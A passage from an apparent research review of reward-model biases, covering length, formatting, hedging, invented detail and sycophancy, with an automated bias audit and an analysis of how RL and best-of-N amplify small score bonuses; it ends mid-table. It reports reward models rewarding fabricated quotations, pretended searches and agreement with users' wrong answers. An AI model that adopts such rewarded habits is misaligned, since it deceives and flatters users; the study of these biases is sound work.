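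In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that a reward model corrected to ignore length everywhere will lose accuracy, because some questions call for long answers and others for short ones. They trained reward models from Vicuna-7B on WebGPT and compared four methods: ordinary training; balancing the data by length; ODIN, which gives length its own reward head; and their own method, ALBM, which also uses the prompt to decide how much length should count.

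| Method | Accuracy | Length–reward correlation | Errors on "length-neutral" pairs | Errors on "length-sensitive" pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37.2% | 44.3% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39.1% | 45.1% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 46.6% | 30.5% |

The group names are misleading, and they make the last two columns seem to show existing repairs going too far. Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, without examining what the question required. As in Arena-StyleConflict, the grouping depends on which answer won, so any model that stops using length as a clue will make more errors where the longer answer won and fewer where the shorter one did.

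The three-to-four-point fall in overall accuracy is better evidence that length carried useful information about the labels. The longer answers may not have deserved to win, though, since WebGPT's raters may themselves have given length too much weight. ALBM had the highest accuracy and almost no correlation with length, yet it still made more errors on the "length-neutral" pairs, so here too a correlation near zero does not mean even treatment.

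A length penalty that reduces bias in one reward model can introduce a slight bias in another. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, divided RewardBench pairs by whether the better answer was longer or shorter. FsfairX's accuracy was 95.1 per cent when the better answer was longer and 77.9 per cent when it was shorter. Subtracting 0.001 from the reward for each character changed these figures to 93.5 and 85.1 and raised overall accuracy by three percentage points. GRM-2B was nearly even without the penalty, at 89.9 and 89.3. The same penalty changed its figures to 88.1 and 91.0, slightly favouring short answers, and barely changed its overall accuracy.

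### From school mathematics to open-ended writing

In school mathematics, a 171-word solution can already contain everything the question asks for, so scoring a padded version of it below a wrong solution is clearly a fault. A lower score for a longer essay or travel plan may be correct, because another 300 words will usually change the content, and readers may disagree about whether the additions help.

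The newer models' correlations also differ between the two settings. On GSM8K, all four are close to zero within prompts, but on AlpacaEval the three Skywork models tend to score longer answers higher, while the Allen Institute's model tends to favour shorter ones. The padding result is therefore poor evidence that Skywork-Reward-V2 will favour shorter answers in general. Fein and colleagues built a new length direction from AlpacaEval answers for their open-ended test instead of reusing the one from mathematics, and they acknowledge that trade-offs between length and correctness are harder to measure in open-ended writing.

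*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found the opposite preference in earlier counterfactual tests on general questions. A group of models that included two from Skywork chose the longer version more often than not. Those two models predate the V2 series, so the difference could come from the newer training data, the type of question or the kind of text the rewriter added.

Testing the V2 models on padded answers to general questions would help separate these explanations. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* describes suitable pairs of answers, some with similar content but different lengths and others with similar lengths but different content, although it uses them for training. People would need to judge the same pairs, because in open-ended writing their judgements are the only check on whether the extra words are padding.

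## Markdown, lists and spacing

Layout should be easier to separate from content than length is, because putting a phrase in bold doesn't change its words, while padding an answer nearly always changes what it says, at least a little. Layout is also easy to measure. Shinoda and colleagues, for example, count the paragraph breaks in each answer. But counts alone show only correlations, so most of the evidence on layout comes from rewriting answers.

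### Six features chosen in advance

Zhang and colleagues also tested models besides FsfairX, removing a feature from each answer and comparing the two versions. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the version with the feature won, counting a tie as half a win.

| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
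| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 84.8 | 47.8 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |

With 200 pairs per feature, a rate between about 43 and 57 per cent is compatible with no preference. All five models favour bold type but agree on little else. The first three compare the two answers and pick one, while ArmoRM and FsfairX score each answer alone. So Skywork-Critic, the only Skywork model in the test, isn't a reward model in the sense used here. Zhang and colleagues tested no InternLM model.

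These win rates don't measure the strength of each preference. GPT-4 Turbo called a tie in 53 per cent of the list pairs. ArmoRM and FsfairX never produced a tie, because two numerical scores almost never coincide, so even a lead of a thousandth of a point counts as a win. ArmoRM's 98 per cent win rate for bold could come from score gaps too small to outweigh any real difference in quality.

Zhang and colleagues also give two cases in which GPT-4's ranking of two different answers changed after one was formatted. In the first, the question is how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts, and both answers give the correct length. GPT-4 preferred answer B to answer A, but preferred A once it had bold type. In the second, about the last word ever spoken, the formatted version of A gained a numbered list but also lost a sentence, so the change in ranking may not be due to formatting alone.

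Leaderboard results are a poor measure of formatting preferences. In every section of RewardBench, fewer than 1.5 per cent of pairs have bold type in only one answer, so a model can strongly favour bold with almost no loss in score. Lists matter more in the safety section, where 12 per cent of pairs have a list in only one answer. The list is usually in the rejected answer, probably because harmful instructions often come as numbered steps.

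### The same features in reward points

Wang and colleagues measured these six features, as well as italics, in V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and reported bias strength instead of win rates. They used 512 prompts from a broad mixture of datasets and 64 how-to prompts about everyday tasks. The margins are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Feature | Broad mixture | How-to questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | +0.39 ± 0.09 | +1.04 ± 0.17 |
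| List | +0.02 ± 0.14 | +2.30 ± 0.28 |
| Affirmative tone | −0.48 ± 0.08 | −0.86 ± 0.16 |
| Italics | −0.60 ± 0.10 | −0.74 ± 0.17 |
| Link | −0.84 ± 0.14 | −0.10 ± 0.18 |
| Exclamation mark | −1.02 ± 0.10 | −0.64 ± 0.18 |
| Emoji | −2.20 ± 0.16 | −1.48 ± 0.20 |

On the broad mixture, bold text is the only feature that raises the score. It does so slightly, by 0.39, which corresponds to a 60 per cent preference on the Bradley–Terry scale. The penalty for emoji is more than five times as large. This penalty is also a style bias, although few people would object to it.

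Lists make no difference to scores on average, but they raise scores by 2.3 points in answers to how-to questions, which corresponds to a preference of about 91 per cent. The preference may be justified, since numbered steps help people follow instructions. Wang and colleagues didn't ask a judge about these pairs, so the result doesn't show whether the preference is a fault.

Lists have almost no effect on general prompts, which also suggests that this model's remaining preference for RM-Bench's more elaborate answers comes at least partly from their extra content, not from the markup.

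### How the automatic audit works

Testing a fixed list of features can only find preferences that somebody already suspected, so Wang and colleagues automated the search. According to their ICML 2026 summary, they aimed to catch a reward model's flaws before those flaws affect the system trained on it. They count an attribute as a bias only if its bias strength is above zero and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, chooses the version with the attribute less than half the time.

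The researchers wrote 20 topics, such as Python debugging, medical advice and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, and had language models generate prompts for each. They searched each topic separately because a preference, such as one for lists, may exist in one topic but not in another.

1. Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
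2. Another language model reads several answers to the same prompt with their scores and proposes attributes that might explain the differences. The team reverses the scores, so that the answers with the highest rewards appear to be the worst, and asks what the low-scoring ones have in common. This steers the model towards flaws. The instructions don't mention reward-model biases, which might prompt it to repeat well-known ones.
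3. After merging similar proposals into at most 64 candidates, GPT-5-mini rewrites sampled answers to add each attribute while changing as little else as possible. It has instructions to leave existing mistakes alone.
4. The reward model scores both versions and the judge picks the one it prefers. The program discards some of the weakest candidates on each measure. From the rest it first keeps those that no other candidate beats on both reward and the judge's dislike, then the next best layer, until it has 16.
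5. A language model writes four variations of each survivor, and the variations compete with their parents in the next round. Five rounds of testing cover about 320 attributes per topic and leave ten.

The researchers then tested the finalists on new prompts with three rewriting models: GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They kept only candidates with statistically significant effects on both the reward model and the judge. After removing duplicates and attributes they didn't consider undesirable, they had 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics.

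The last stage uses a third set of prompts. Each rewriter gives one p-value for the reward model's preference and one for the judge's. If the three p-values for the reward model, in increasing order, are p₁, p₂ and p₃, the combined value is

p = 17 × 2p₂

Using the middle p-value means at least two rewriters must show the effect. The 2 corrects for choosing among rewriters, and the 17 corrects for testing 17 candidates. The result must be below 0.01, and the same calculation must succeed for the judge. One candidate that failed, long bullet points in lists of TikTok ideas, raised the reward by 6.37 points with one rewriter but by only 0.27 and 0.99 with the others.

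### The ten biases that held up

Ten of the 17 candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows results averaged over the three rewriters. The last column is the percentage of comparisons in which the judge chose the version with the attribute.

| Topic | Attribute | Reward effect | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up events | Quotation from a named official or agency, without a source | +1.21 | 13 |
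| The model's consciousness | Brief explanations in brackets | +1.72 | 34 |
| The model's consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | +0.79 | 12 |
| Political opinions | Opening that promises objective analysis "as an AI" | +1.27 | 39 |
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | +1.16 | 2 |
| Conspiracy theories | Praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism | +0.56 | 22 |
| Conspiracy theories | Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | +2.82 | 21 |
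| Conspiracy theories | Encouragement to gather evidence | +1.21 | 33 |
| Unethical requests | Short checklist for reporting the behaviour | +1.47 | 20 |
| Unethical requests | Common mistakes that lead to discovery | +1.19 | 34 |

Only the triple spaces are purely layout. Most of the others add a claim or advice. The researchers tested invented detail separately because of the unsourced quotation.

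One of the seven rejected candidates, ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!", is closer to a pure style effect than most of the ten. It raised the reward by about 0.9 points with all three rewriters. The audit only counts a stylistic habit as a bias if the judge disfavors it, so it rejected this one because the judge chose each version half the time, even though it is a style bias.

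### Triple spaces

The triple-space attribute began with a typing error. One of the sampled answers about politics contained a typo, and the language model proposed typos as an attribute. The search then changed the idea step by step:

| Round | Attribute | Reward effect | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6 |
| 2 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0 |
| 3 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22 |
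| 4 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3 |

The reward model gave the first two low scores, as it should. They stayed in the search because the judge rated them even lower, and the program discards only some candidates for low reward. The early numbers come from batches of 16 or 32 prompts, so the drop from 0.91 to 0.41 may be noise. On the final test, the effect was 1.27, 1.20 and 1.00 points with the three rewriters, and the judge preferred the normally spaced version 98 per cent of the time. The average effect of 1.16 points corresponds to a 76 per cent preference for text that is plainly worse to read.

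Wang and colleagues then tried triple spaces on all 20 topics, with 240 comparisons in each. These are some of the results:

| Topic | Reward effect of triple spaces |
|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | +2.37 |
| The model's consciousness | +2.31 |
| Political opinions | +1.39 |
| Medical advice | +1.09 |
| How-to questions | +0.25 |
| Dream interpretation | −0.67 |
| School mathematics | −1.42 |
| Python debugging | −2.20 |
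| Short scientific explanations | −2.34 |
| Workplace emails | −3.68 |

Triple spaces clearly raised the score in 11 topics and clearly lowered it in seven. The average effect over all 20 topics is only +0.07, so an audit that pooled them would have missed these effects.

The researchers observe that the preference tends to appear in conversational requests for plain text. That explains the results for code, but not the strongly negative effect for scientific explanations, which are also plain text. Odd spacing may instead make the text harder for the network to process and pull every score towards the middle, which would help answers that normally score badly and hurt those that score well. Two of the three political examples in the paper decline to give an opinion, which a reward model might well score low, while small models can write a decent email. This is a guess, but anyone with the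 data could check it by comparing each answer's original score with the change the spaces caused.

### Rewrites of short refusals

The weakest part of the audit is the claim that each pair of answers differs in only one attribute. By definition, a rewriter should produce both versions, which would cancel some side effects, but to save money the team used the sampled answer unchanged as the version without the attribute. Any other change the rewriter made therefore counts towards the attribute's effect. Some sampled answers also already had the attribute (a third already praised vigilance), which would tend to make the measured effect too small.

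In the published examples, many of the sampled answers to awkward questions are bare refusals. In one, the suggestion to see a mental health professional turns a five-word refusal into an 18-word answer. The rewriter had instructions to keep the length about the same, which is impossible when adding a sentence to a five-word answer. The reward model may simply score a refusal higher when something follows it. That might account for several of the ten biases, though not the one for triple spaces, which add no words. Adding an unrelated but harmless sentence of the same length would test this explanation.

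Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-mini check the rewrites, and it gave between 78 and 86 per cent of each rewriter's work a perfect score for changing only what was necessary. However, GPT-5-mini was itself one of the three rewriters. When a language model guessed the attribute from sample pairs, 93 per cent of its guesses were essentially right. This shows that the attribute was the most noticeable change, but other things may have changed too.

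The search also used only GPT-5-mini for rewriting, which could favour attributes that work well when that model does the rewriting. If the paper lists its results in the order it names the rewriters, GPT-5-mini produced the largest reward effect for 12 of the 17 candidates, compared with about six expected by chance. The final test guards against effects that appear only with GPT-5-mini, but an average over three rewriters may still be somewhat inflated.

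### A language model as the standard

The researchers expect the choice of Claude as judge to matter little, which is surely right for triple spaces or fake quotations. Their claim is weaker for bracketed explanations and the promise of objective analysis, where the judge still chose the version with the attribute in more than a third of comparisons. Some readers would welcome a short definition of a technical term. The researchers didn't collect ratings from other people to check these less obvious cases.

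The audit can only report an attribute if its judge, Claude, prefers responses without it. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo favoured all six formatting features. If Claude has similar preferences, the audit will miss a reward model's excessive preference for headings or bold type, because both models will choose the same version. This could be one reason why so few of the ten biases involve layout.

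Thirteen topics produced no candidates, which could mean that the model has few biases there or that the search missed them. The researchers tested the first step by giving an artificial bonus to answers with headings, lists or an affirmative opening. The language model was most likely to propose the right attribute when some sampled answers had it and others didn't. The language model can't find an attribute that never occurs in the samples. None of the sampled political answers had triple spaces, so only the later variations could find that attribute. A search with five rounds found more than a single round with the same number of attributes, but the team ran each version only once. The audit covers just one reward model, so its list can't be assumed to hold for the other V2 models, let alone InternLM's.

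### Adding and removing a suspected cause

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from a reward model's individual decisions instead of topics. They train a language model, the explainer, to read two answers and state what made the reward model score one higher. Each explanation must name a feature that an editor could add or remove, such as "uses bullet points for clarity". A rewriting model then adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removes it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower it. They then train the explainer further on these results, using explanations that passed both tests as the preferred examples.

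The second edit, which removes the feature, is a useful safeguard that Wang and colleagues' audit lacks. If adding a feature raises the score only because the rewriter also tidies the text, removing it should raise the score too, which would show that the feature doesn't explain the increase. To keep the edits small, a language model first quotes the words that show the feature in each answer, and the rewriter bases its edits on those words.

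He and colleagues studied three reward models, including V2-Qwen3-1.7B. On 300 new pairs, the best explainer's explanations passed both tests 41 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for GPT-4o without special training. More than half failed at least one test, even though any score change in the right direction counted as a success.

To find biases, He and colleagues keep an explanation only if it passes both tests and the reward model disagreed with the human preference for that pair. These preferences are for whole answers, so a person may have rejected an answer because of a factual error even though they liked its layout. GPT-5.5 then groups the remaining explanations and filters out those that don't look like biases.

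The published list of biases is for RM-Mistral-7B, which comes from neither Skywork nor Shanghai AI Laboratory. From 50 pairs, the method found six:

- padding that repeats the same content
- polished or technical wording
- restating the user's own details
- adding applications that nobody asked about
- more assertive phrasing
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

None of the biases the researchers reported in the model concerns layout. They did identify a preference for visible structure, such as lists and headings, as one of 15 general tendencies in the same model, but they didn't class it as a bias.

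He and colleagues ran the same search on V2-Qwen3-1.7B and used the results to build training data, but they don't list the biases it found. They didn't test any InternLM model. The closest thing to a published style effect for the Skywork model is a single example. Its prompt states that FM systems are used for entertainment and asks what is used for entertainment. Deleting "According to the statement" from a correct answer lowered its score from 2.27 to 0.86, although the phrase adds nothing the user doesn't know. Adding it to the bare answer "FM system" raised the score from −1.82 to −0.62, but the rewriter also changed "system" to "systems", so better grammar may explain part of that gain.

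## Confident tone, invented detail and agreement with the user

Unlike bold type, a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure" is partly substance, because it helps the reader judge how far to trust an answer and whether to check it. Invented details and agreement with a user's mistake also change what the reader believes. A reward model shouldn't give the same score to versions of an answer with and without one of these features, so researchers must decide which version should score higher before they can call a preference a bias.

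### Where a hedge belongs in the ranking

Fein and colleagues propose an order for four versions of an answer:

r(correct, direct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, direct)

A hedge encourages readers to check an answer. This helps when the answer is wrong, because they may find the mistake, but when it is correct they check needlessly instead of acting on it at once. Correctness still matters most, so even a hedged correct answer should score higher than any wrong one.

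A reward model has to estimate which answers are correct, and this complicates the last step of the ranking. Suppose the four versions are worth 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0 to a reader, and the reward model gives an answer a probability p of being right. Then

expected value of the direct version = p

expected value of the hedged version = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

The direct version is worth more at p = 0.9 (0.90 against 0.74), the hedged version is worth more at p = 0.3 (0.38 against 0.30), and the two are equal at p = 0.5. A sound reward model will therefore sometimes favour the direct version of a wrong answer, because it overestimates the probability that the answer is correct. A reward model is at fault if its preference for directness stays the same whatever its estimate of p.

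### Hedged and direct answers

Fein and colleagues tested the five reward models from their length experiment on about 27,000 questions from four sets. GSM8K-MC is a multiple-choice version of the school mathematics set, MMLU covers 57 academic subjects, PlausibleQA supplies plausible-sounding wrong answers, and BigBench is a broad collection of reasoning tasks. Answers came in a direct version, which begins "The answer is", and a hedged version, which begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

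The first comparison uses only wrong answers, so the hedged version should score higher in most cases. The table shows the percentage of cases in which it did.

| Reward model | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.7 | 37.6 | 31.2 | 38.9 |
| V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 1.8 | 2.9 | 6.0 | 10.3 |
| V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.3 | 6.1 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 2.4 | 8.3 | 10.0 |
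| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 5.6 | 28.3 | 62.6 | 8.5 |

All five models favour direct wrong answers overall. The only exception on an individual dataset is the Allen Institute's model on PlausibleQA. The three Skywork models show this preference more strongly than the older DeBERTa model.

Mistaking wrong answers for right ones cannot explain figures this low, as a second comparison shows more clearly. Fein and colleagues compared scores for the direct and hedged versions of the correct answer, separating questions the model had ranked correctly from those it had ranked wrongly. In the second group the model had in effect scored the correct answer as wrong, so it should score the hedged version higher. On MMLU, V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored the direct version higher 99.7 per cent of the time in the first group and 98.6 per cent in the second. In mathematics both figures were 100 per cent. The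 Allen Institute's model came closest to the right pattern, again on PlausibleQA, where it scored the direct version higher 84.6 per cent of the time in the first group and 23.5 per cent in the second.

The third comparison pairs a correct answer with a wrong answer stated directly. When the correct answer is hedged, accuracy falls by 22.6 percentage points on average. The paper gives each model's average penalty and its accuracy on hedged answers for each set. The second column of the table below averages those accuracies, and the first column adds the penalty to that average.

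| Reward model | Accuracy, correct answer direct | Accuracy, correct answer hedged | Penalty in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 50% | 40% | 9.4 |
| V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 59% | 28% | 30.6 |
| V2-Qwen3-8B | 76% | 53% | 23.1 |
| V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 46% | 27.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 75% | 52% | 22.6 |

Seven extra words reduce three good reward models to roughly the level of guessing. Under the ranking, a hedged correct answer should score somewhat lower than an unhedged one, but not lower than a wrong answer.

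It is less certain how far this extends beyond the experiment, which used one phrase at the start of very short answers. Fein and colleagues report no comparison with a neutral opening of the same length, such as "Having read the question, I think the answer is", so some of the penalty may apply to any preamble. V2-Llama-3.1-8B also takes about half a point off for an affirmative tone, which fits that explanation. The phrase is also odd in some settings, since an assistant that isn't sure about a school sum gives a reader good reason to doubt it. The models resisted hedged wrong answers most strongly in mathematics. In a longer answer, a careful writer would usually hedge one claim and state the rest plainly, and a reward model might score that quite differently from a general disclaimer.

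### Confidence labels

A second test measures whether a reward model's preference for stated confidence tracks the model's own reliability. The idea comes from *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2025), in which Leng and colleagues attached confidence ratings from 0 to 10 to answers and recorded how the reward scores changed. Fein and colleagues use the labels "low", "medium" and "high" instead, because some reward models favoured particular numbers.

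For each question, they first check whether the reward model scores the correct answer highest. They then attach each of the three labels to that answer and note which version scores highest. The result is the rank correlation between the preferred label and whether the model ranked the answers correctly.

| Reward model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.350 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 0.271 |
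| V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.182 |
| V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.068 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 |

A correlation of 1 would require the model to favour a higher label on every question it ranked correctly than on any it ranked wrongly. A model that could do that would be unlikely to have made the mistakes. A more realistic ideal is a model whose labels match its chances of being right. Suppose it ranks 90 per cent of one half of the questions correctly and favours "high" there, and ranks 50 per cent of the other half correctly and favours "low". Its labels are as informative as they can be, yet the correlation is only 0.44. By that standard V2-Llama-3.1-8B's 0.350 is respectable, while the two Qwen models' labels are much less informative.

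The correlation also doesn't measure the overall level of confidence. A model that favours "high" when it is right and "medium" when it is wrong scores a perfect 1, even though it never favours "low". The test adds labels only to correct answers, so it doesn't show directly what happens when a wrong answer is labelled "high".

These gaps may explain why the two tests rank the models so differently. V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the best correlation here and the second-largest penalty for hedging. A reward model can prefer a lower label for answers it rates as doubtful and still penalize the phrase "I'm not entirely sure" in every answer. The BIASREDUCER paper by Liu and colleagues similarly treats assertive wording and hedging as separate attributes, because a reward model might respond to only one of them.

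A much smaller test by Nadaf gave the opposite result for Skywork's first generation. The 8-billion-parameter model scored more confident versions of an answer 2.08 standard deviations lower, while ArmoRM scored them 2.40 standard deviations higher. Each figure comes from only two pairs of answers, too few to outweigh results from thousands of questions.

None of these experiments includes an InternLM model, and InternLM2-7B's average on JudgeBiasBench doesn't show how it handles assertiveness or sycophancy separately.

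### Specific details about events that never happened

False precision, like a confident tone, can make an answer sound knowledgeable. In the automatic audit of V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the 20 topics consisted of questions about plausible but made-up events, such as an unannounced change in a video game. A good response is to say that the event can't be confirmed. In the search, the reward model favoured answers with an unsourced quotation from an official or agency, and Wang and colleagues suspected that this was a special case of a broader pattern.

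They therefore wrote a new attribute by hand, before seeing the final test results. An answer with this attribute contains specific invented details and subtly false information. The rewriting models had instructions to keep the answer's length and tone and to leave refusals as refusals. Adding the false details raised the reward by 2.52 ± 0.51 points, which corresponds to a preference of about 93 per cent on the Bradley–Terry scale. Claude, the judge, chose the version with the false details in only 15.6 per cent of comparisons.

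Some of the additions in the published examples of the quotation attribute are crude. One original answer is a refusal to discuss a newspaper's publication history. In the rewrite, the editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe", says "That's false." Another rewrite adds a denial from the game's developer to an answer that couldn't confirm a feature of *Elden Ring*.

The evidence is less certain for pretended searches, in which the model claims to have just looked something up and reports what it found. This attribute raised the reward by 2.68 points with one rewriter but by only 0.19 and 0.67 with the others. It failed the final test, partly because Claude, the judge, didn't clearly object to it. With the rewriter that produced the largest gain, Claude chose the pretended search 56 per cent of the time. Claude can read only the text, so it can't easily tell whether a search took place.

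The same difficulty probably explains much of the reward model's behaviour. A network with 8 billion parameters can't look up an obscure event, and in most training pairs, the better answers probably contain more specific names and statements. Skywork's annotators checked facts in only a small share of the 26 million pairs.

Part of the 2.52-point gain may not come from the invented detail, because many of the original answers are one-sentence refusals, and this reward model may score those higher when any text is added. Even so, the model scored answers higher after a rewriter added falsehoods, which is a serious failure in a model meant to select accurate answers.

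The reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favored vague answers far more than people did, which seems to be the opposite result. But that test used questions about research on language processing, and its vague answers contained more claims than the specific ones. The two results are compatible if additional claims raise a reward model's score whether or not they are true. No experiment has tested that explanation on a single model.

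Wang and colleagues point out that a policy can learn such a habit from the scores only if its answers sometimes show it. On that basis the quotations are the smaller risk, since only 1.6 per cent of the sampled answers had one before any rewriting, compared with nearly 15 per cent that had a pretended search.

### Agreeing with a wrong suggestion

Fein and colleagues test for sycophancy only on questions that have a right answer. They keep only the questions on which a reward model scores the correct option highest. They then add a suggestion to the user's message, such as "I think the answer is" followed by one of the options, and check whether the reward model gives its highest score to the answer that agrees with the user.

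| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| V2-Qwen3-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 58.3% | 99.6% |

Ideally the first column would be 0 and the second 100. V2-Qwen3-8B comes closest, although a wrong suggestion still changes its choice on almost a quarter of the questions it had answered correctly.

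V2-Llama-3.1-8B got all of these questions right without a suggestion, but nearly 11 per cent of them wrong after a correct one (second column). A correct suggestion should do no harm, so some of the model's original successes must have been near ties that any change to the prompt could tip. If a wrong suggestion tips at least as many near ties, agreement with the user accounts for at most 20 of the model's 31 points in the first column. Subtracting the second column from the first in the same way leaves about 20 of 24 points for V2-Qwen3-8B and almost all 58 for the Allen Institute's model.

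Near ties also make it debatable whether zero is the right target. A user's opinion is evidence. Suppose a reward model gives its own answer a 75 per cent chance of being right and the only alternative 25 per cent, and suppose that users who suggest an answer are right 80 per cent of the time. If the user suggests the alternative, its probability rises to

(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.57

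The filter selects questions that the model got right, including some on which it had little reason to be sure. Siding with the user on those questions would be reasonable, even though the experiment would count it as sycophancy.

A better sign of trouble is a model that follows wrong suggestions as readily as correct ones. Fein and colleagues also report how often a model that had been wrong on its own adopted a correct suggestion. In school mathematics, V2-Llama-3.1-8B adopted the user's wrong answer 51.0 per cent of the time when it had been right on its own, and the user's correct answer 50.2 per cent of the time when it had been wrong, so the accuracy of the suggestion made almost no difference. On MMLU, the figures were 23.9 and 43.4 per cent, so the model resisted wrong suggestions more than correct ones. The Allen Institute's model had the highest rate of adopting wrong suggestions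 in mathematics, at 75.6 per cent, but it adopted correct ones 96.3 per cent of the time.

In that model, the same tendency to change its choice produces both harmful and helpful agreement, which shows why the bias is hard to isolate. Fein and colleagues tried to remove the direction associated with agreement, but they couldn't reduce harmful agreement without losing some helpful agreement or making other trade-offs. Liu and colleagues' results for V2-Qwen3-1.7B also suggest that the signal overlaps with others. Of the seven attributes they studied, the one labelled sycophancy was the most influential on RM-Bench Hard, although few of its prompts contain an opinion to agree with.

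Some of the apparent deference to the user might instead be an effect of repetition. A suggestion mentions one option a second time, and a reward model might favour an answer simply because the prompt draws attention to it. In a separate test, Fein and colleagues listed the options in a sentence and varied their order. V2-Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in mathematics differed by 24 points depending on whether the correct answer came first or last, compared with about 3 points or less on the other three sets. It also followed wrong suggestions most often in mathematics. Having the user say that the answer is *not* a particular option would separate the two explanations, because a model that follows the user would then avoid that option, while one that favours whatever the prompt repeats might still choose it.

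Flattering a user is also different from agreeing with them about facts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* used 100 generated questions that contain an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques, and compared answers with more agreeable versions. The reward models chose the agreeable version about as often as people did, though often in different pairs. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people. Developers who use such models to label preference pairs could therefore introduce a bias towards flattery that human labellers would not have introduced.

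## What models learn when trained or selected by these scores

Developers use reward scores to choose among many answers or to train a model repeatedly. Both uses can turn a style preference of a fraction of a point into a large change in the model's writing.

### From a small bonus to a large drift

Suppose a policy's answers to a prompt average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, and that quality varies independently of length. The reward model adds 0.3 points for every 50 words above the average:

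score = quality + 0.3 × (words − 200) / 50

On the Bradley–Terry scale, a 0.3-point gap between two equally good answers means only a 57 per cent preference for the higher-scoring one. If the correct answer in a benchmark pair leads by two points, adding 50 words to the wrong answer would not change the winner.

Best-of-N compares answers from the same policy, which are often much closer in quality. If quality and length follow normal distributions and σ is the standard deviation of quality, the winner's expected length is

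200 + 50 × m_N × 0.3 / √(σ² + 0.3²)

where m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The table gives that length in words for a prompt on which quality varies widely and for one on which it hardly varies.

| N | m_N | σ = 1 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 215 | 249 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 225 | 284 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 234 | 311 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 241 | 334 |

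In the σ = 1 column, the bonus does little harm. With 256 samples, the winner is 2.7 points better than the average answer, compared with 2.8 without the bonus. In the σ = 0.1 column, the same bonus makes the winner two thirds longer than average, while quality rises by only 0.09 points out of a possible 0.28. The drift depends on the size of the bonus relative to the remaining differences in quality, so it should be worst on easy prompts and for policies that already answer well.

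Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of candidates to limit the drift. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, with a coefficient β that sets its strength. The policy that maximises reward minus this penalty is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_start(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

With β = 0.1, a bonus of 0.3 multiplies an answer's odds against an equally good answer without it by e³, or about 20. With β = 0.02, the factor is over three million. Real training stops long before this optimum, but each update pushes the model in that direction.

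Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), used in two of the experiments below, samples several answers to a prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The standard version also divides each answer's difference from the average by the spread of scores in the group. If the answers are otherwise equally good, a bonus of a tenth of a point can then have as much influence as several points would in a group with more varied scores.

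### Two policies trained on RM-Mistral-7B

In the BIASREDUCER paper, Liu and colleagues trained two small policies with GRPO on Chatbot Arena prompts. The reward model was RM-Mistral-7B, which is not one of the Chinese models. They trained each policy once with the original scores and once with an edited reward head meant to depend less on attributes such as length and sycophancy. After 80 rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers to 100 new prompts. The table shows average quality from 1 to 10, the share of answers judged unnecessarily verbose or sycophantic, and the average length.

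| Policy | Scores used in training | Quality | Verbose | Sycophantic | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
| | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
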